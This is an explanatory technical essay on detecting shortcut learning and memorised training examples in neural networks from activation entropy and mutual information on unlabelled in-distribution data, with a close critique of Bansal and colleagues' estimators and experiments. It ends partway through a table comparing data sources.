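# Detecting memorisation from activations on unlabelled in-distribution data, and using it to choose between trained models

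## What memorisation is and why it is hard to test for

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a category, using layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and outputs one number, which is its activation for that input. Running a thousand images through a network therefore gives a thousand activations for each neuron.

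Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its neurons, until its outputs match the labels (the correct answers) on a set of training examples. People want the network to generalise, meaning that it is also right about examples outside the training set, and it matters where those examples come from. In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that the same process produced both and chance alone decided which examples ended up in training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution.

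*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) retells a medical case that shows why the difference between in-distribution and OOD data matters. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well whether a patient had pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. For this classifier, new scans from the original hospitals are in-distribution, while scans from other hospitals are OOD.

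### Shortcuts and stored examples

*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) uses "memorisation" for two different ways of failing to generalise. Heuristic memorisation is learning a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general, such as the hospital token. Example-level memorisation is storing individual training examples with their labels, including wrong labels.

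A digit classifier that relies on colour is a common example of a shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes how to make one from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Every image is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images. A quarter of the images are deliberately mislabelled, so a classifier that uses only shape can get at most 75 per cent right. Colour predicts the label better than shape does, and a network trained in the ordinary way learns to use it. The network's accuracy is 87.4 per cent under the training conditions and 17.1 per cent when the link between colour and label is reversed.

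In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration that a network can store its training examples. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Nothing about a picture then predicts its label, so a network can only fit the training set by storing it. An Inception image classifier with about 1.6 million weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set and 9.78 per cent on the test set, where guessing gives 10. The same design, trained on the true labels with the same settings, also reached 100 per cent on the training set but 85.75 per cent on the test set, so training accuracy does not distinguish the two networks.

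### What ordinary test accuracy picks up

The standard check for memorisation is accuracy on a held-out part of the same data, and it does catch memorised noise. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of corrupted labels from none to all, the networks always fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent, the rate for random guessing. Such a drop in accuracy is easy to see, but measuring it requires correct labels for the held-out examples.

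Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network can learn by the tests they pass, which separates shortcuts from overfitting. A rule based on overfitting features works on the training images but fails on held-out images of the same kind, while a rule based on shortcut features works on both and fails only on out-of-distribution data. In their toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons always appear in the other two corners. A small network trained on these images did very well on new ones with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Rules based on location, shape or the number of white pixels all solve the in-distribution test, so accuracy on that test cannot distinguish them.

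The same thing happens with coloured digits. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), ordinary training gave high accuracy on test images whose colours were paired with the labels as in training, but below-chance accuracy when the pairing was reversed.

In-distribution accuracy is also a poor basis for choosing between trained models, because models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how they handle basic syntax. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on in-distribution data, but between 0 and 66.2 per cent on pairs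 that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor").

### HANS and the cost of challenge sets

The subject-object pairs come from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, which is a labelled test set built to expose a suspected shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) presented it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI might make three assumptions, namely that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words, any unbroken stretch of the premise, and any complete grammatical unit inside it. A model that made the first assumption would infer "the doctor paid the actor" from "the doctor was paid by the actor". They had good grounds for suspecting this assumption, since 2,158 examples in the MNLI training set support it and only 261 contradict it.

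All four models tested, including BERT, scored high on the MNLI test set. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, their accuracy was in most cases under 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Getting to that result took a fair amount of labour:

- McCoy and colleagues wrote thirty sentence templates, five that support each shortcut and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 examples from each.
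- They chose a vocabulary in which the nouns and verbs go together plausibly, and extended it by hand, so that a model could not find the answer by spotting absurd sentences.
- They admitted certain verbs only if MNLI contained them at least 50 times in every relevant construction.
- They gave a portion of the set to 95 crowd workers and three linguists to see whether it was unfairly hard. The crowd workers got 76 per cent right and the linguists 97.

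HANS covers three shortcuts in one task. McCoy and colleagues mention another plausible shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears, which HANS was not designed to find. Someone would have to think of it and build another set to test for it. Bansal and colleagues criticise challenge sets in general because they cover only the features someone chose to test, and the many more that remain are hard to identify.

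Once someone has identified a shortcut, it may not be very hard to fix. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8 per cent of MNLI's size, and most of the retrained models did very well on HANS. When the added examples left out some sentence types, the improvement did not always carry over to those types. The most worrying shortcuts are therefore probably the ones nobody has thought of, because there is no challenge set for them.

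Looking inside the network might fill the gap. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that these 100 BERT models split into essentially the same two groups whether they are divided by score on the word-overlap part of HANS or by the basin they ended up in. A basin is a connected region of weight settings with low error. Models that rely on the shortcut differ internally from those that don't, even though their ordinary accuracy is nearly identical.

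### Two other meanings of "memorisation"

Much of the literature uses the word for something else. The most common formal definition is a leave-one-out comparison, which Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, set out as follows for a training example *i* with input *x* and label *y*:

mem(*i*) = Pr[prediction on *x* is *y*, trained with *i*] − Pr[prediction on *x* is *y*, trained without *i*]

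The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A mislabelled photograph scores close to 1 if the network predicts its incorrect label only when the photograph is in the training set, while a typical photograph scores close to 0 because the network would classify it correctly either way.

Estimating memorisation scores directly from the definition would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, if the standard deviation of the estimates is to stay below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead train a few thousand networks on random 70 per cent subsets of the data and, for each example, compare the networks that were trained on it with those that were not. The score still describes a training procedure and a dataset, so a single trained network is not enough to compute it.

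A shortcut would barely raise the leave-one-out score, since removing one green digit from thousands leaves the link between colour and label intact. A high score is also not necessarily a bad sign. About 32 per cent of the examples in ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, scored 0.3 or more, and removing them lowered test accuracy by around 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to many of the examples being rare but genuine, so that storing one helps with the few similar cases in the test set. In *SoK*, a survey of the competing definitions, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) adopt the leave-one-out version and conclude, partly from this evidence, that memorisation is not the same as overfitting.

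When the labels are shuffled, anything the network memorises is useless, and memorising more means generalising worse. Both are much less clear with natural data, which makes it harder to treat example-level memorisation as a warning sign.

In the same experiments, Feldman and Zhang tried an estimate that needed less compute because it retrained only the last layer on top of a fixed network, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples. They take this as evidence that most memorisation happens in the deeper representation rather than the final layer. This is encouraging for methods that use activations.

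The other common meaning is verbatim recall by language models. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) count a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produces the next 32 exactly. Some of these passages occur many times in the training data, such as software licences, some are simple patterns that a model could continue without having stored them, and some are neither. Questions of copyright and privacy depend on this kind of recall, but it has little to do with whether a classifier learned a shortcut.

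### What an evaluator may have to work with

How far anyone can test for shortcuts and stored noise depends on the data at hand.

| The evaluator has | Which allows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled OOD data, such as a challenge set | Accuracy where a suspected shortcut fails | Someone must suspect the shortcut and build the set |
| Labelled in-distribution data | Ordinary held-out accuracy | Reveals stored noise, but a shortcut can pass |
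| Unlabelled in-distribution data | Activations, and statistics computed from them | No accuracy of any kind; the link to generalisation needs separate evidence |
| The weights alone | Norms, which measure the overall size of the weights | No view of how the network responds to real inputs |

The subject here is the third case. Measures of this sort are label-free, meaning they do not use the correct answers for the examples they run on. Bansal and colleagues argue for this approach because it removes the need for specialised labelled sets, and they use norms as a baseline.

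Two networks can give the same answer to every picture but compute it differently, and activations record some of that computation. Activations on in-distribution data might therefore reveal a shortcut, even though Geirhos and colleagues consider it impossible to tell a shortcut from the intended rule on such data, because their argument is about outputs. Activations still don't show which rule people wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that what counts as the intended solution depends on the observer. At best, a statistic computed from activations detects some general sign that tends to accompany shortcuts, and only experiments can show whether such a sign exists.

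### Entropy, mutual information and Kendall's tau

Bansal and colleagues look for that sign by measuring entropy and mutual information (MI). Entropy measures how widely one neuron's activations spread over their range across examples. It is low for a neuron that outputs nearly the same number for every image and high for one whose outputs are scattered evenly. MI measures how much information one neuron's activation gives about another's on the same input. It is zero when two neurons vary independently and high when they always rise and fall together. When MI is high across a network, many neurons carry much the same information, so diversity between them is low.

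Testing whether such a quantity can rank models requires a score for how well two rankings agree, usually Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose five models generalise in the order A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and a label-free measure ranks them A, C, B, D, E. The two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs of models and disagree on one, B and C, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.80. Each further pair in the wrong order lowers tau by 0.20.

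With so few models, tau changes in coarse steps and can be high by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those give a tau of 0.80 or more, so a random ranking would reach that about 4 per cent of the time.

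## Measuring entropy and mutual information in a network's activations

Bansal and colleagues run S unlabelled examples through a trained network and record the activation of each of its N neurons on every example. This produces a table with S rows and N columns, from which they calculate everything else. In their label-noise experiments, S was 10,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

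Each column gives one entropy value, and each pair of columns gives one mutual information (MI) value. Bansal and colleagues rank networks by mean entropy and mean MI. They expect networks that rely on shortcuts to have low entropy and high MI, and networks that store examples to have high entropy and low MI.

### Entropy from bins

For each neuron, Bansal and colleagues divide the range of its activations into equal bins, usually 100, and count how many examples fall into each. The neuron's Shannon entropy is

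H(A) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(1/pⱼ)

where A is the neuron, pⱼ is the share of the S examples whose activation falls in bin j, and the sum runs over all bins that are not empty. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with 1 bit equal to about 0.69 nats. With 100 bins the highest possible entropy is log 100 (6.64 bits or 4.61 nats), which a neuron reaches if every bin holds the same number of examples.

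The paper's pseudocode also divides the total by S after summing over the bins, a step that is not part of this definition. This looks like a slip. With that step, no entropy measured on 10,000 examples could exceed 0.0005 nats, but the mean entropies that Bansal and colleagues plot for their small image networks lie between about 1.5 and 3.3. Dividing by S would not change a ranking as long as every model ran on the same number of examples.

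Outliers are a more practical problem, because the bins stretch to cover the whole range. For example, a neuron whose activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 9,999 images has an entropy of 4.61 nats. If one more image produces an activation of 10, the bins become ten times as wide, the other 9,999 images fit into ten of them, and the entropy halves to 2.30 nats.

Finer bins raise the entropy. Doubling the number of bins adds nearly 1 bit for any neuron whose activations spread smoothly, so differences between such neurons hardly change, but a comparison between models needs the same number of bins throughout. Other researchers fit the bins to the data. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses adaptive bins to compare networks with different activation functions, without adjusting the number of bins to the size of the activations. Some ways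 of fitting the bins would be useless for measuring a single neuron's entropy. For example, if each of the 100 bins held the same number of examples, every neuron would have an entropy of log 100.

The choice of layer and the size of the network also matter. Bansal and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one to four layers, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They found the expected trends at each depth, but the entropies lay in different ranges, so they concluded that networks of different capacity are probably not directly comparable.

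### A worked example with 16 inputs

Bins can also give the MI between two neurons, and this version is easy to work out by hand. Lay the bins of neuron A along one side of a grid and those of neuron B along the other, so that each input falls into one cell. The joint entropy H(A, B) is the entropy of the shares in the cells, and

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Suppose there are 16 inputs and each neuron has 4 bins. Neurons A and B have identical activations, with 8 inputs in the lowest bin and 8 in the highest, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Only two of the 16 cells in their joint histogram contain any inputs, with 8 in each, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. This equals each neuron's entropy, so either neuron's bin determines the other's.

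For neurons C and D, by contrast, each of the 16 cells contains exactly one input. Each neuron has 4 inputs in every bin, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the joint entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The MI is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so knowing C's bin does not help predict D's.

Suppose that only 8 inputs are available for C and D, and that they fall into 8 different cells, with 2 inputs in each bin of either neuron. Each neuron's entropy is still 2 bits, but the joint entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the most that 8 inputs can give. The MI is therefore 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, which is as high as two identical neurons scored, even though C and D are unrelated.

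| Pair | Inputs | Entropy of each neuron | Joint entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, identical | 16 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C and D, unrelated | 16 | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| C and D, fewer inputs | 8 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |

This version of MI can never be negative, so for unrelated neurons every sampling error pushes it upwards. With 100 bins per neuron, the grid has 10,000 cells, so 10,000 examples average one per cell. Two independent neurons with evenly spread activations would have an estimated MI of about 0.56 nats instead of zero. The entropy estimate for each neuron would be only about 0.005 nats too low, because each of its 100 bins would hold about 100 examples. At this sample size, binning is therefore reasonable for entropy but poor for MI.

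### MI from nearest neighbours

Bansal and colleagues estimate MI from the distances between neighbouring points instead of from bins, using the method that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004). The method is also common in other fields. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026), for example, adopts it because the choice of bins affects the estimated MI and it is unclear which binning scheme has the least bias.

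For two neurons A and B, the steps are:

1. Treat each example i as a point in a plane, with its two activations as coordinates.
2. Find the distance εᵢ from that point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small whole number. The distance between two points is the difference in A or the difference in B, whichever is larger.
3. Count the other points whose A activation is less than εᵢ away, whatever their B activation. Call this count aᵢ, and the corresponding count for B, bᵢ.
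4. Average over all S examples in the formula below.

I(A; B) = ψ(k) + ψ(S) − (1/S) Σᵢ [ψ(aᵢ + 1) + ψ(bᵢ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. It satisfies ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n. The result is in nats.

If the two neurons are closely related, examples with similar activations in A also have similar activations in B. Few points then lie within εᵢ in one neuron but outside it in the other, so the counts stay small and the MI is high. If the neurons are unrelated, many examples have similar activations in A but not in B, so the counts grow and the MI falls towards zero.

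Kraskov and colleagues use the same distance εᵢ to estimate the two single entropies and the joint entropy, rather than estimating each separately with the same k. For a given k, neighbours are further apart in the plane than along one axis, so the errors in separate estimates would probably not cancel when combined. Sharing εᵢ avoids most of this mismatch.

In their simulations, the estimates for independent variables were zero to within statistical errors of about 0.001 or less. They conjectured that the method is exact in this case but had no proof. For correlated variables with bell-shaped distributions, the method's systematic errors were about a tenth of the best earlier algorithm's, except with very large samples. Gao, Oh and Viswanath later proved that the estimate converges to the true MI as the sample grows (*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, 2016).

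Increasing k makes the estimates less noisy but adds systematic error. Kraskov and colleagues suggest a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes.

Independent neurons have a true MI of zero, and their estimates scatter around zero, so some estimates must be above the true value. Bansal and colleagues' description of the estimate as a tight lower bound on the true MI is therefore too strong.

### The formula as Bansal and colleagues print it

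The formula in Bansal and colleagues' appendix has ψ(aᵢ) and ψ(bᵢ) where Kraskov and colleagues have ψ(aᵢ + 1) and ψ(bᵢ + 1). The two formulas agree if Bansal and colleagues' counts include the point itself, which is at distance zero, because each count is then one higher. They don't specify whether the counts include it.

If the counts exclude the point itself, the printed formula overestimates MI by the average of 1/aᵢ + 1/bᵢ. The error varies between pairs of neurons. With 10,000 examples and k = 3, it is roughly 0.01 nats for two independent neurons with evenly spread activations, because the counts are around 170. For two identical neurons, each count is 2 and the error is 1 nat.

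The error tends to grow with the MI, so it mostly stretches the scale without reversing the order. Networks with clearly different mean MI should still be ranked correctly, but two with nearly equal mean MI could swap places, especially if one has a few very similar pairs of neurons and the other has many moderately similar ones.

The second version of Kraskov and colleagues' estimator does use ψ(aᵢ) and ψ(bᵢ), but it also subtracts 1/k and measures a separate distance along each axis. Bansal and colleagues' formula does neither, so it is not the second version either.

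### Near-copies, exact zeros and skewed activations

The nearest-neighbour method is least accurate for pairs of neurons that nearly duplicate each other. Two neurons with identical, continuously varying activations have infinite MI, but the estimate depends only on S and k. With 10,000 examples and k = 3, the estimate is ψ(10,000) − ψ(3), or 8.29 nats.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that this ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the sample size, so the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true MI. They traced the problem to the assumption that points spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. This assumption fails when two variables are almost functions of each other, because the points then lie along a thin line.

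They address this by fitting a tilted rectangle to the neighbours and correcting for the empty space around it. In tests with 5,000 points, the original estimate levelled off as they reduced the noise in the relationship, while the corrected estimate kept rising.

The ceiling on MI probably affects how networks rank only if many neurons are near-copies of each other. In a text model trained on a shortcut, Bansal and colleagues found that most pairs of neurons had an MI of around 0.9, far below the ceiling for a few thousand examples. But the ceiling does show that their entropy and MI estimates are on different scales. MI can't normally exceed the entropy of either variable, but here an identical pair gets 8.29 nats, while 100 bins allow an entropy of at most 4.61 nats.

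Exact ties cause a different problem. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs, so two neurons may both output zero on hundreds of examples. The distance to the k-th neighbour is then zero, and no other point can be closer. Kraskov and colleagues warn that any method based on counting neighbours gives wrong results on such data, and they recommend breaking ties by adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, also reports that duplicates can cause significant bias unless the user adds noise or transforms the data. Bansal and colleagues' pseudocode has no step for handling ties.

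Rescaling or smoothly stretching either neuron's activations doesn't change the true MI, but it can change an estimate from a finite sample. Kraskov and colleagues advise rescaling both variables to the same variance and making very skewed ones more even. In one of their tests, the method failed on the raw values but gave excellent results after they took logarithms.

### The cost of comparing every pair

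A layer with 768 neurons, the width of the language model RoBERTa-base, has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 pairs. Comparing neurons across all 12 layers as well as within them raises the number to about 42 million. Entropy takes far less computation than mutual information because it needs only one pass over the examples for each neuron.

The amount of computation for each pair of neurons depends on how the program finds neighbours. Comparing every example with every other takes about 100 million comparisons for 10,000 examples, or nearly 30 trillion for all pairs in a layer of 768 neurons. Kraskov and colleagues consider this method acceptable for up to about 300 examples and give faster ones that sort the examples or divide the plane into boxes. The computation for the box method grows in proportion to the number of examples if the data are smooth.

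A newer family of estimators trains a small neural network to approximate the MI between two variables, for example by learning to predict the distribution of one from the other. Bansal and colleagues rejected these estimators because each pair of neurons would need its own network, so a single layer would require 294,528 training runs.

Bansal and colleagues define the MI values as a full N × N table, which includes each neuron's MI with itself. If the mean includes these entries, they add about 8.29/768, or 0.01 nats, for a layer of 768 neurons. This doesn't affect comparisons between networks of the same width, but in a layer of 10 neurons the entries would add 0.83 nats, which is another reason not to compare networks of different sizes.

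### What pairs of neurons miss

Measuring MI between pairs of neurons misses some relationships that involve three or more. Suppose neurons A and B switch on and off independently, each on half the time, and neuron C is on whenever exactly one of them is. Knowing only A or only B doesn't help you guess C, so all three pairs have an MI of zero, even though any two of the neurons determine the third.

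Bansal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that MI should in principle cover sets of neurons and that pairs are an approximation. Kraskov and colleagues extended their estimator to any number of variables, but a layer of 768 neurons has about 75 million groups of three. Another option is O-information, which measures dependence among three or more variables. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) uses it alongside the Kraskov estimator.

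A low mean mutual information shows that pairs of neurons share little information on average, but the neurons may still depend on each other in larger groups.

### The dispute over MI in deterministic networks

Researchers have argued for years about whether the mutual information (MI) between a network's input and a whole layer means anything in a deterministic network, one that always produces the same activations for the same input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured this MI for a network with 4,096 possible inputs by sorting each neuron's activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. In their plots, the MI with the input fell during training, an effect known as compression, and researchers then debated whether compression helps networks generalise.

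*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts that Saxe and colleagues disputed the link between compression and generalisation by building a simple linear network that generalised without compression. They were also among several groups who pointed out that in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or constant.

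Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, different inputs almost always produce different activations in a layer. The layer's exact activations therefore identify the input. This makes the mutual information (MI) between the input and the layer infinite for continuous inputs. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, the MI is always ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, whatever the network has learned. When they recomputed the MI with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached that constant, which showed that the fall in MI plotted in earlier studies came from the width of the bins.

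Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned estimate measures how clustered the activations are. During training, inputs of the same class produce increasingly similar activations, so more of them end up in the same bin. The estimate also depends on how wide the bins are relative to the gaps between clusters. In the extreme case described in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), the bins are wider than the gaps, so most of the data fall into one bin and the estimate drops almost to zero.

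To obtain a meaningful mutual information (MI), Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron. This barely affected accuracy on MNIST, where networks with small amounts of noise made 50 or 51 errors on average, compared with 50 without noise. The MI in the noisy networks varied with the degree of clustering. They also found evidence that compression may not cause generalisation.

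The proof does not apply to the MI between two neurons. Both depend on the input, but usually neither is a function of the other, since two photographs that produce the same activation in neuron A can produce very different activations in neuron B. The MI between A and B is then finite and changes with the network's weights. It is infinite only in special cases, such as when B is an exact copy of A.

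Like entropy, however, MI depends on the scale of measurement. If an evaluator treated the S examples as the only possible inputs and read every activation at full precision, each example would usually give A a different value. That value would identify the example and therefore the activation of B, so nearly every pair of neurons would have an MI of log S. Estimators avoid this by working at a coarser scale, set by the bin width for entropy and by k for MI. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) notes that changing k changes the size of the structures the method detects. Repeating the measurement with different values of k would therefore be a sensible check on a ranking.

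Low entropy and high MI in a single network are not enough to diagnose a shortcut. Suppose every neuron in a two-class network has one narrow cluster of activations for each class. If the classes are equally common, each neuron has an entropy of about 1 bit and each pair of neurons has a binned MI of about 1 bit, the same as neurons A and B in the example with 16 inputs. A shortcut that predicts the class perfectly on the examples could produce this pattern, but so could the feature people wanted the network to learn. An evaluator therefore needs other networks trained on the same task for comparison.

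## Shortcut learning: low entropy and high mutual information

Bansal and colleagues expect shortcuts to lower entropy and raise MI, probably because a shortcut is a simple function of the input. For example, if a digit's colour, red or green, is enough to predict its label, many neurons come to encode the colour. Each neuron's activations then cluster around two values, and the neurons' activations rise and fall together.

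Bansal and colleagues mention this reason only in a footnote, as one of several possible explanations for the pattern. They also tested whether entropy and MI merely track a network's complexity, measured by norms. On coloured digits, the correlations between three norms and the two measures ranged from 0.14 to 0.58 in absolute value. Validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out labelled data) correlated much more strongly, at 0.96 with mean entropy and 0.85 with mean MI. The size of the weights therefore doesn't account for the pattern, although norms are a crude measure of how simple a function is.

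### Concentric circles

A toy task illustrates the idea. A two-layer network has to classify points by whether they lie on the inner or outer of two concentric circles. The boundary between the classes is curved, so the network has to combine both coordinates of each point. Bansal and colleagues then add a third feature that tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so the network can classify most points by checking only that feature's sign.

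The network trained with the extra feature had a nearly uniform activation pattern across its neurons. It had lower entropies than the network trained without the feature, and higher MI between most pairs of neurons. Bansal and colleagues formulated their hypothesis from this result, so the evidence for it has to come from their other experiments.

### Coloured digits

Colored MNIST is Bansal and colleagues' version of the red and green digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, with green for 0 to 4 and red for 5 to 9. The parameter alpha sets the share of the 50,000 training images that follow this rule. They trained ten three-layer MLPs at each of five values of alpha (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). The validation set pairs colour and label differently, so a network that relies on colour scores badly there.

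As alpha rose, MI rose, validation accuracy fell, and entropy fell in all three layers, with an especially sharp drop at alpha = 1. But at alpha = 1, where colour predicted the label perfectly, the pairs of neurons were spread evenly over the whole range of MI values, so many still shared little information.

Bansal and colleagues don't specify which colour they gave the training images that break the rule, only that every image is red or green. There are two possibilities:

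- **The opposite colour.** At alpha = 0, every low digit would be red and every high digit green, which is a perfect shortcut again. The setting without a shortcut would be alpha = 0.5.
- **A random colour.** There would be no shortcut at alpha = 0, and at alpha = 0.5 the colour would still match the label in 75 per cent of images.

Random colours seem more likely. With opposite colours, the hypothesis predicts low entropy at both ends of the scale and the highest entropy in the middle, but entropy fell all the way from alpha = 0 to alpha = 1. This argument assumes that the hypothesis is right, but the review experiment described below gives some independent support for random colours. There, Bansal and colleagues call the data at alpha = 0 the "generalizing training set".

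The sharp drop at the end makes sense if the colours were random. At alpha = 0.75, one image in eight would then still have the wrong colour, so a network that used only colour would get those images wrong in training and could reduce its errors by learning shape as well. At alpha = 1, there would be no such errors to reduce. Smaller differences in alpha may be hard to detect, because entropy and MI vary widely within each network. Bansal and colleagues give 0.5 as an example of a difference that could be hard to see.

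### Adjectives in film reviews

The second synthetic shortcut uses IMDb reviews. Bansal and colleagues kept reviews that contain at least one of five positive adjectives, such as "great", or at least one of five negative ones, such as "awful", but not both. This left about 6,000 reviews.

In 67 per cent of these reviews, the adjective already agreed with the label. Bansal and colleagues strengthened this shortcut by changing labels to match the adjective in a share of the remaining 33 per cent, and alpha here is that share. Agreement therefore ranges only from 67 per cent at alpha = 0 to 100 per cent at alpha = 1, with about 75, 84 and 92 per cent at the three middle values.

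They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small six-layer language model, five times at each setting. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Entropy in the last two layers fell as alpha rose, again most sharply at alpha = 1, where most pairs of neurons had an MI of about 0.9. Two neurons that shared only the predicted class would have an MI of about 0.69 nats if the classes were equally common, so a peak near 0.9 is roughly what one would expect if the neurons shared the class and little else.

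Entropy differed clearly between alphas only towards the end of the network. In the first layer, it was low and about the same for every alpha. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stores such shortcuts mostly in later layers. Another possible reason is that DistilBERT could already recognise words like "great" before fine-tuning, so its early layers had little to learn. By contrast, the digit networks started from random weights, and their entropy fell in every layer. For a fine-tuned model, averaging entropy over all layers would probably weaken the signal.

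Relabelling the reviews may also make the network memorise some of them. At alpha = 0.5, half of the negative reviews that contain a word like "good" have been relabelled as positive. If Bansal and colleagues chose them at random, nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other half, so a network can fit both halves only by storing individual reviews. Storing examples should raise entropy, while the shortcut should lower it. At alpha = 1 every label follows the adjective and this conflict disappears, which may be part of the reason entropy drops so sharply there.

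### Gender in biographies

Bansal and colleagues also studied naturally occurring shortcuts in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of about 400,000 biographies where the task is to predict each person's occupation. Gender can serve as a shortcut because some occupations are skewed. For example, most of the professors' biographies are of men.

They used RoBERTa-base models that Orgad and colleagues had fine-tuned on different training sets, with five random seeds. Some models were trained on the original mix of men and women, and others on a mix balanced within each occupation, either by leaving out examples of the more common gender or by repeating examples of the less common one. The text was either raw or scrubbed of pronouns and other words that indicate gender.

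Bansal and colleagues measured how much information about gender each model's activations contained by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts gender from the activations. They scored the probe by compression, meaning how much shorter a description of everyone's gender becomes when the activations are available. High compression means that gender is easy to extract, but it doesn't prove that the model uses gender to predict occupation, since activations can contain information that has no effect on the model's answers.

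The model trained on the original raw text had the lowest entropy, as predicted, but the entropies of the models trained on balanced or scrubbed data followed no consistent order. Entropy therefore identified the most biased model but was not much use for choosing among the debiased ones.

MI did better. In the last layer, models with higher compression had more neuron pairs with high MI, and the raw and scrubbed models fell on opposite sides of the plot. All the models had similar compression and MI in the early layers, then gradually separated on both measures in later layers. MI therefore seems to track gender information through the network rather than differ between models for some unrelated reason.

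The gap between raw and scrubbed models could also come from differences in the text they were measured on. Bansal and colleagues don't say whether they measured the scrubbed models on scrubbed text. If they did, many neurons may have shared information about pronouns in the raw text simply because the pronouns were there.

### Animals and their surroundings

The fourth experiment uses NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in various contexts. Bansal and colleagues took six animals, with about 10,000 training images, and built two training sets. In the unbalanced set, each animal appeared in one of the common contexts: bears on grass, dogs in water, cats in autumn scenes, birds in dim light, horses outdoors and sheep on rocks. In the balanced set, every animal appeared equally often in all six contexts. Both sets also included images in contexts specific to one animal, such as a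 roaring bear.

They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with four blocks of layers, from scratch on each set, with five random seeds. Entropy was higher for the balanced set in all four blocks, and the networks trained on the unbalanced set had more pairs of neurons with high MI. Both results fit the hypothesis.

With only two training sets, though, it is hard to be sure that the shortcut caused the difference. The unbalanced set is also less varied, because each animal appears in only one common context instead of six, and less variety might lower entropy on its own. A third set with every animal in the same single context would be just as limited in variety but have no such shortcut, so it would help separate the two explanations.

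### Which examples the activations came from

Bansal and colleagues write that the examples they use come from a distribution similar to the training set's, and they repeat the claim on their project page. Their descriptions of the data only partly support it.

| Experiment | Shortcut in the training data | Examples used for the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour goes with the label, depending on alpha | Not stated; the shortcut does not hold in the validation set |
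| Sentiment Adjectives | 67 to 100 per cent of reviews obey it | Not stated; the shortcut does not hold in the validation set |
| Bias-in-Bios | Gender goes with occupation in the original set | Held-out biographies, sampled to be balanced |
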